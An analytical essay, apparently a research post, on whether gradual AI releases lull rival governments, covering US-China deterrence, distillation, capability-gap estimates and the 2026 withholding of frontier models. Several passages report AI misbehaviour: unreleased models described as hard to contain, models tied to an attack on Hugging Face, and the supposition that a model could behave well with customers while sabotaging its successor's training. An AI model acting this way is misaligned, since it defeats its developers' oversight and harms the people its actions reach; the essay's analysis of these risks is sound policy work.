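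States have attacked data centers, though the known cases happened during wars. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, in response to an American military operation. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted one of them, in Bahrain, because it supported American military and intelligence work. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Guards also reportedly threatened the Stargate AI data center in the United Arab Emirates if the United States bombed Iran's power grid.

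Iran named a target and a condition, so the United States could tell what would trigger an attack. China is not known to have made a comparable statement. Iran's condition was unrelated to AI progress, so Iran would presumably have made the same threat if Stargate had been running last year's models.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as real even without an announcement. On that view, the important questions are whether American officials expect China to act and whether they expect it less than they did in 2022. These episodes provide no measure of either. Officials may never have taken the possibility seriously, in which case releases could not have made them take it less seriously.

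### What else could explain the record

Mythos was a large advance, it was particularly good at hacking, and Anthropic withheld it. Any of these could explain why it worried Beijing more than ChatGPT did. Testing whether rivals get used to AI advances would require several similar releases, with nothing else changing between them.

The list of episodes is also biased toward strong reactions, because people remember the launches that provoked them. Dozens of American and Chinese models came out between R1 and Mythos without a notable response from the other government. If most of those launches belonged in the table, the record would look more like habituation, or like two governments sensibly ignoring minor products.

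China may have softened its response in the summer of 2026 for diplomatic reasons. Bloomberg's sources said that Beijing wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September. Beijing still publicly rebuked Anthropic in late August while setting out terms for talks on AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), but criticising a company is safer for a government than threatening the company's home country.

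Public calm about AI in China is hard to interpret. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. But people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they are afraid of being left behind, and outsiders could mistake that fear for optimism.

People in China may also keep their doubts to themselves. Lawfare reports that reprisals have made criticism of state surveillance rare there, and that police in Shanghai questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween. A Chinese expert who thought the government was being complacent about American AI might also hesitate to say so, although criticising American AI itself is much safer than criticising state surveillance.

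The public record is weakest on the reactions that matter most for deterrence, because governments usually keep sabotage secret and can threaten each other privately. If Chinese hackers had secretly sabotaged an American training run in 2025, China would appear not to have reacted that year.

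## What public releases tell and give a rival

China's silence about most American models may have a simpler explanation than habituation. When an American company releases a model, Chinese engineers can test it and learn how to build something similar. A government that knows roughly how far ahead its rival is, and expects to reach the same point within months, has little reason to attack a data center.

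### What a rival learns by testing a model

Abecassis objected that MAIM lacks a clear line that anyone could monitor. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress toward superintelligence is itself harder to observe than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Governments would mostly watch chips, data centers and computing power, but a lead could also come from a better algorithm, which is much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for roughly this reason. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Research is spread across many companies and sites, and spying on them could start a crisis, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the work.

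Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed warnings. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage the effort. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design until China was already dominant.

Public releases can prevent some false alarms. If China notices an enormous new data center in Texas, and the company that runs it then launches a somewhat better coding assistant, Chinese officials have an innocent explanation for the building. They can also get the assistant's test scores without spying, and those scores reflect whatever algorithms the company used, including ones no satellite could detect. Arnold makes a similar point about China's open-source models, which give the United States some transparency.

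Public releases help a rival much less against a missed breakthrough, because the developer may have kept back something far better than what it released. If progress came in a burst, the release might also arrive after the burst was over.

The American government already studies Chinese models in this way. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, so CAISI ran it on its own servers and tested it on programming, hacking, science and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by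 ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger.

Chinese institutes could do much the same with American models, although they would usually have to query them over the internet instead of downloading them. They can also read American developers' safety reports and American analysts' writing about China. In September 2026, the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published a translation of a CNAS report that put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind American AI. The introduction advised readers to approach it critically, as a guide to how Americans think.

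A rival can have all this information and still get used to the releases, since habituation requires seeing them. But a government with good measurements can tell an ordinary release from an alarming one, so its calm about ordinary releases is less likely to extend to alarming ones.

### What a release conceals

Public versions of American models have filters that block some dangerous requests. CAISI tested versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with those filters switched off to measure what the models could do. An official in Beijing with an ordinary account could not switch the filters off, and so could not always tell whether a model was unable to write a piece of attack software or the filters had blocked the request. Public releases therefore probably reveal least about hacking and biology, the areas a security ministry would most want to know about.

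The United States learns more from Chinese open-weight releases. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten tests of its ability to write working attacks, and people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

A release also reveals little about how the company made the model. Epoch AI's public data gives a release date for GPT-5.2 but no figure for the computing power used to train it. Suppose two companies reach the same test score, one with all its computers and the other with a tenth of its own. The more efficient company could probably go much further within months, but a rival would see the same score from both.

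JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties, so outsiders rarely see the state of the competition until some event exposes it. R1 was one such event, and Americans panicked because it revealed bad news for them. A release can calm a rival only if it shows that the rival has little to fear.

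### How releases help a rival catch up

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported using it to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

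AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. It traces how distillation spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

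Distillation transfers only selected skills from the original model, and a developer using it still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A country that relied only on distillation would always be somewhat behind, but the leader would find it hard to get far ahead while that country could still get answers from the leader's models.

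Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have begun to call theft.

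Tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, suggest that some abilities are harder to acquire than others. British and American government testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so about 20 times each.

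The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This would make sense if public American models refuse to write attack software, because a developer cannot train on answers it never receives. Releases would then help a rival more with everyday programming than with the abilities that most threaten it.

Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this was much easier than breaking into an American AI laboratory. But better hacking models would make China better able to sabotage an American project. American releases could therefore strengthen China's threat to the extent that they help Chinese developers build such models.

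Open weights help Chinese developers in a different way, because a company can download a competitor's model and modify it directly. According to JPMorganChase, the top five developers of open-weight models on one popular leaderboard in October 2025 were all Chinese. American companies benefit too. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), a China Daily editorial, complains that Washington treats Chinese AI as a threat while leaving American companies free to distil Chinese models. The best American models remain closed, so Chinese companies can copy their answers but not their parameters.

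### Who in China can use American models?

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services to the American public but not in mainland China, where censors also block ChatGPT. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking software that connected to its models from China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Both also restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing models.

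These rules mostly exclude ordinary users and have not kept out determined engineers. Alibaba researchers wrote openly in April 2025 about using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material, and a Chinese intelligence service could presumably open an account through a foreign company.

If gradual release makes people comfortable with AI through daily use, releases of American models should have little of that effect in China. A teacher in Wuhan is more likely to get used to AI through DeepSeek or Kimi. She may come to see AI as a normal part of life, but she would learn little about American progress and might reasonably conclude that her own country was doing well. Most officials are probably in a similar position.

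Restrictions on Chinese developers tightened in the autumn of 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. On 19 November, a new American rule began to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more.

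Chinese developers are already looking for ways around the restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Even so, the delays are some of the best evidence that access to American models had been helping Chinese developers.

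### How far ahead is the United States?

CAISI's July assessment implies an American lead of about six months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In May, CAISI had estimated from nine tests that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Two of the tests used non-public questions, which developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

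Other estimates make the lead look negligible. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, when the best American model led by 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, the smallest on record.

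A model can score only a few percent below another and still be many months behind, because the size of the gap depends on the test, as it did with the two ARC tests. The table shows some of CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, an American model that was already public.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
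| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| Writing working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

The mathematics test is so easy for both models that it hardly separates them. The American model did almost twice as well on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A Chinese official who looked only at well-known public tests might think China had nearly caught up.

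Months are a better unit, but estimates in months also depend on the method. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at intervals and rarely have identical scores. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in July. China is six months behind if measured from the January model, which it has overtaken, and two months behind if measured from the May model, which it has yet to match. A line drawn between the two American models reaches 110 in March, which puts China four months behind. The analyst prefers to fit a line like this to the whole series.

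China could also fall dangerously far behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind the United States. If AI's ability on some measure doubled every six months, a six-month lead would make American AI twice as capable as China's on that measure. If automated research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lead would make it eight times as capable.

The lead may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Some Chinese developers had doubts even before the latest restrictions. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening," according to Egypt Independent.

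### Calm for a good reason

A state that expects to stay close behind its rival has a good reason not to act against it. Delaney gives this as one reason China might not sabotage American AI. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can steal the leading models late in the race, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate China. Delaney's counterargument is that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

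China may also care less about AGI than Silicon Valley does, as Stokes suggests. Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said Chinese policymakers want AI that improves factories, hospitals and schools. A government with that aim could see a few months' delay as a minor inconvenience.

From outside, a government that is relying on catching up with the United States looks the same as a habituated one. But the habituated government might stay passive even as the United States pulled away, while the other would have a new reason to act once it saw that it was failing to catch up.

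A muted reaction to a rival's model can look like habituation when the model is just not competitive. DeepSeek's V4 caused much less of a stir in the United States in April 2026 than R1 had the year before. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations explained that V4 could not compete with the best American models and gave no sign that China was closing the gap. In July, Kimi K3 did seem to close it, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes a jolt to Silicon Valley. Americans seem to have been reacting to the size of the gap rather than getting used to Chinese releases.

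The restrictions of November 2026 may provide a similar test in China. If Chinese officials were calm because they expected to keep up, they should become more alarmed as their companies fall behind, even if American models keep improving in the usual small steps. If they were just used to American releases, the growing gap should not alarm them much. Beijing would resent the restrictions in either case, so complaints about chips would be weaker evidence of alarm than new objections to what American models can do.

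Internal documents would be better evidence, but no relevant ones are public. A government counting on catching up would probably have forecasts of how far behind China would be, and perhaps plans for what to do if the gap exceeded some number of months. Documents could also show habituation, for example if agencies had stopped testing new American models closely because each one seemed routine.

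The visible evidence fits somewhat better with the view that Chinese officials expect to catch up. Chinese state media emphasise the shrinking gap, and Chinese engineers study American models closely enough to train on their answers. But officials who take the 3% figure at face value may be calm because they are reasoning correctly from a mistaken estimate of the gap.

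## What changes when the strongest models are held back

The estimates of China's lag all compare models that outsiders can test. For much of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that they used themselves or shared with a few partners, so a Chinese official could follow every launch closely and still misjudge American progress.

The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released model. Some gap is normal because companies test models before selling them. Public releases are a slightly late but reliable guide to progress if the gap stays at two months of progress, but they become less reliable if it grows, and a rival may not notice.

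### How closely releases followed progress in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, then launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore waited about two months for a comparable model and still could not use all its abilities.

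Anthropic publicly announced Mythos and explained why few people could use it, which is how Chinese officials came to worry about it. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces the industry's new caution to the Mythos models. By August, OpenAI had also held models back, and it said it was pausing development of some while it worked on possible misalignment.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before launching it on 3 September. Two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding tool Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its release. Productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes this as an example of AI companies benefiting from their best models before anyone else. A rival that dated Astra's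 effects from the launch would have missed the gains OpenAI had already made by using it internally.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Someone who followed OpenAI only through its launches would have seen GPT-6.2 come directly after GPT-6.

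OpenAI also showed what one model could do without releasing it. On 6 October, the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Chinese mathematicians could read the proofs but could not test whether the model was equally good at hacking or chip design.

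*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people in the debate wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

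The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to convert into months. Public evidence supports the claim in mathematics, at least. That same month, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

CAISI put the American lead at about six months, but the real lead depends on how long each side holds back its best models. It is nine months if American companies hold theirs back three months longer than Chinese companies do, and less than six if Chinese companies hold theirs back longer. Each government knows more about its own companies than about its rival's, so Beijing and Washington could arrive at different figures.

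### What Anthropic paused

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced several delays at once in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and reporters had trouble telling them apart. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had pushed back the model's training, although the article's headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

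The table separates the four decisions. The effects in the last two columns are inferences.

| What Anthropic delayed | Terms | Effect on internal progress | Effect on the internal–public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Little or none | Widens it |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring | Slows it | Limits its growth |
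| Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | Slows it slightly | Limits its growth slightly |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Slows it slightly | Limits its growth slightly |

A company that stops releasing models can keep improving them, and might even do so faster because it has fewer products to prepare. But a foreign official could easily take the halt in releases as a sign that American AI was slowing down.

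Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, or parameters, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

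The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much less from it. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate doesn't include the effect of moving staff to safety and security work. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, and Nolan reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow from the teams that build its models.

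The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

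Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on the whole industry. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Like Abecassis, he thinks AI's role in research grows gradually, and he wants the wait to set a limit at some point in that growth.

A wait avoids part of the difficulty rivals have in drawing a red line. Officials would only have to decide whether a new model was significantly better than the last, rather than agree on the month when research became fully automated. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's index suggest that companies could dispute that decision too.

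Even holding back each model for 60 days may not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two." Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

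### Why the gap may widen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but wants to add the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). For example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for research unless Fable was also available to the public.

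Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. If progress speeds up, a three-month-old model will be further behind the newest one than it would be today. Companies may also wait longer to release each model, because preparing a product takes a lot of work. They have to build filters and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, consult lawyers, and train the model for tasks such as making slides, which do nothing for AI research. A company racing toward superintelligence might decide that its staff's time was better spent on research.

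Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI may be a year or two from fully automating some office jobs. If each launch then threatened another group of workers, a company might continue its research in private to avoid a backlash from the public or the government.

This is almost the opposite of the idea that gradual releases lull governments. If launches made a government complacent, a company would have no reason to hide its models from it. Patel even counts "waking up the public and governments" among the benefits of the proposal. But this reaction is mainly an American response to lost jobs, and Beijing might not share it.

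AI companies already have some financial incentive to use their models internally. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes a passage in Patel's essay that cites a leaked investor letter. By the letter's estimate, roughly a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

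These are an investor's estimates, and they also show that most Claude use still came from outside the company. Those customers help pay for the computers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and its new shareholders will presumably expect sales to grow. While several companies remain within months of one another, any company that stopped selling its best models would lose customers to its rivals. Patel's prediction is more plausible for a later stage, when a single company is well ahead and investors will finance it without a product.

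### The case against releasing the best models

Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason to hold back models that people could use to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Filters don't stop everyone, and a determined user may keep rewording a request until it works. Patel would let companies take as long as they need to build safeguards, provided they don't use the model to build its successor in the meantime. He argues that a company that can't control a model well enough to sell it should certainly not trust it with AI research.

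Patel goes too far in considering the problems of public release a subset of the ones a company must solve before letting a model do AI research. A model that faithfully follows instructions is fairly safe among trusted researchers but dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. Anthropic paused its releases because of misuse filters, which mainly guard against that danger. AdamYedidia, who was largely persuaded by the essay, also doubts that a trouble-free period on the market would prove a model safe for research. A model might behave well with customers and still sabotage the training of its successor.

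An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Holding a model back does not prevent its theft. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he warned, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

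A company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights, but running the model on other firms' computers gives it more places to guard. However, China would worry less about the gap between internal and public models if it believed it could steal the best internal model whenever it wanted. Better security at Anthropic would remove that reassurance and make it harder for Chinese spies to find out what the company had built.

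Releases can also help a rival catch up, mainly through distillation. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign developers could not use them to speed up their work during the 90 days. Such refusals would not stop a Chinese company from training on the model's answers to programming questions, which might be nearly as useful. A rule that bound only American companies would also give Chinese companies time to close the gap.

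Amodei thinks the United States has room for some delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A six-month lead would cover a single wait of 60 or 90 days, but it might not cover a wait for every new model unless export controls also kept China from catching up.

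### How a rival could misread the gap

Suppose a company's AI improves by one point a month. Every two months, the company releases the model it had two months earlier. A rival sees regular steps of two points, and the public model is two points behind the internal one just after each release.

The company then stops releasing models but continues its research at the same rate. Ten months later, the gap has grown to 12 points. If the company now reveals what it has, the rival sees a jump six times as large as any before.

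During those ten months, a rival that trusted public releases would probably be too calm because its officials would not know about the latest advances. Their calm could be mistaken for habituation, in which officials know about each advance but react less to it. Accurate intelligence would alarm the uninformed officials at once but would have little effect on habituated ones.

If Washington took their silence to mean that Beijing would accept a decisive advance, it would be discounting an untested threat. The threat might still fail, because the rival could learn of the advance too late. In the earlier example of a shift in power, acting at the start was worth 0.5 to the rival, but acting after the advancing state's share has secretly reached 0.8 is worth only 0.1.

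A rival government might instead notice that the launches have stopped and assume the worst. It would then be reacting to models it had never seen, possibly much more strongly than they warranted. It would be responding to the absence of an event it had come to expect, which is not habituation either. Even a real decision to stop training could alarm it, because a company that keeps training in secret would also stop launching products.

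A rumour about encryption suggests how this might happen. In late November, people in the industry began saying that an AI company, usually named as Anthropic, had found a way to break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the internet. Elon Musk repeated the claim online. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) links to a Reuters report that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. Even Germany, an American ally, had to investigate whether a private company in California could read its secrets.

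On 30 November, Anthropic reported a much milder result, in which unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, explained that the attack only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards and put no current data at risk. The next day, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the affair a "nothing burger."

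That verdict lasted until 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had nothing to do with the papers on quantum attacks, so anyone who relaxed on 1 December did so because of the wrong discovery. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, so the most frightening version of the rumour still looks exaggerated.

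The rumour, the dismissal and the disclosure all happened within about a week, and a government could have been too frightened at the start of that week and too calm in the middle. Both mistakes would have come from a lack of information about models that only the companies could use, not from repeated product launches.

The December disclosure was also a small example of a hidden jump becoming public. A larger one might be the news that a company had fully automated its research several months earlier. A rival used to product launches would have no experience of such news, so habituation would probably do little to weaken its response. The rival might therefore be most alarmed at a time when American officials, after years of silence from Beijing, least expected it to act.

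A shock of this kind could come without an announcement. The Hugging Face attack revealed the abilities of unreleased models by accident. A spy or a disgruntled employee could also reveal such abilities, and the rival would then have to decide whether to believe the source.

### When caution looks like concealment

Outsiders find it hard to tell why a company is withholding a model. Siegler lists several suspected motives for the leading companies' pauses in summer 2026: shutting out competitors, cutting spending before going public, and coping with a shortage of computers. Siegler also takes seriously the possibility that the companies were frightened by what they had built. A Chinese official would also have to consider whether the American government wanted to keep the best models for itself.

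The precautions that make a dangerous model safer are much the same as those that would keep a weapon secret. Anthropic limited who could use one of its models, tightened security against theft and stopped releasing its best work. By August, the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their general release, according to Siegler. If it does, American officials will learn about each new model before their Chinese counterparts can test it.

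The weaknesses in cryptography show how reasonable caution could look hostile. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them promptly to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Publishing the details immediately might have helped criminals, and waiting gave defenders time to prepare. But the National Security Agency, which advised the public on moving to safer encryption, also spies on foreign communications. The Chinese government cannot check what the agency did with the information before December.

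To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposed in September that each frontier company let outside evaluators verify its commitments by giving them roughly the same access as its employees. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. This should make it harder for Anthropic to fake a pause, but it would reassure Chinese officials only if they trusted those organisations, which have no obligation to report to China.

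Even well-informed Americans were unsure about the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining its latest models, in which case it could spend the six weeks on later stages of training and lose nothing. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Beijing could hardly rely on an employee doing so, since it had been suspicious of Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

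A rival may also read a warning as advertising. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. According to Tangermann, they ended the day up more than 15% as the encryption rumours spread. If investors pay more for a company that may have something too dangerous to sell, foreign officials have some reason to doubt that the danger is real.

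Patel's rule would reduce this uncertainty, because a rival could test each model for 90 days before that model helped build the next. But the suggestion that public models refuse to do frontier AI research would take away much of the benefit. Chinese testers could measure how well a model wrote software or solved equations, but they would not know how close it was to replacing the researchers who made it.

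## Whether threats should be made credible again, and how

A Chinese threat to stop American AI could weaken because officials in Beijing lose the will to act, or because officials in Washington stop believing that Beijing would act. Whether that would be bad depends on what the threat does while people still believe it. It may hold back a dangerous race, or it may start a war that would not otherwise happen.

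### Is a weaker threat a loss?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that threats to sabotage a rival's AI are "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state bidding for total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and a proportionate threat of sabotage only preserves a balance of power. They do not expect the threat to work forever, but they hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can check on each other's projects more reliably.

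A payoff table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helps show what a credible threat could change. It describes the race as supporters of racing see it, a view the two philosophers reject. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Each state gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

Suppose that fear of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3. If both states are already holding back, neither gains by starting to race. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race too, because racing is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. On these assumptions, a threat of sabotage is better at preserving a joint slowdown than at starting one.

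Mazarr restates the RAND objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies could hardly measure a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could then prevent the strike. Worst of all, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the three colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

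These objections partly conflict, since a threat that nobody believes should not make anyone paranoid. They are most consistent if Beijing means its threat and Washington doubts it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that much of the danger comes from the race itself, because governments could misread each other's progress and attack too early even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. They are right, but an official doctrine of sabotage would probably lead more people to plan attacks and look for reasons to carry them out.

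Mazarr also thinks the danger of a sudden takeover is exaggerated. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps," at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when absolute dominance was possible. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new weapons. He predicts that leaders will see this and feel less tempted to attack.

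Gradual releases would then calm rivals for a good reason, and losing the threat of sabotage would hardly matter. But a series of small steps can still lead quickly to a decisive advantage. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion, and that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden advantage might act on that belief.

### How likely is the threat to work?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and puts a probability on each:

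1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If China does act, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

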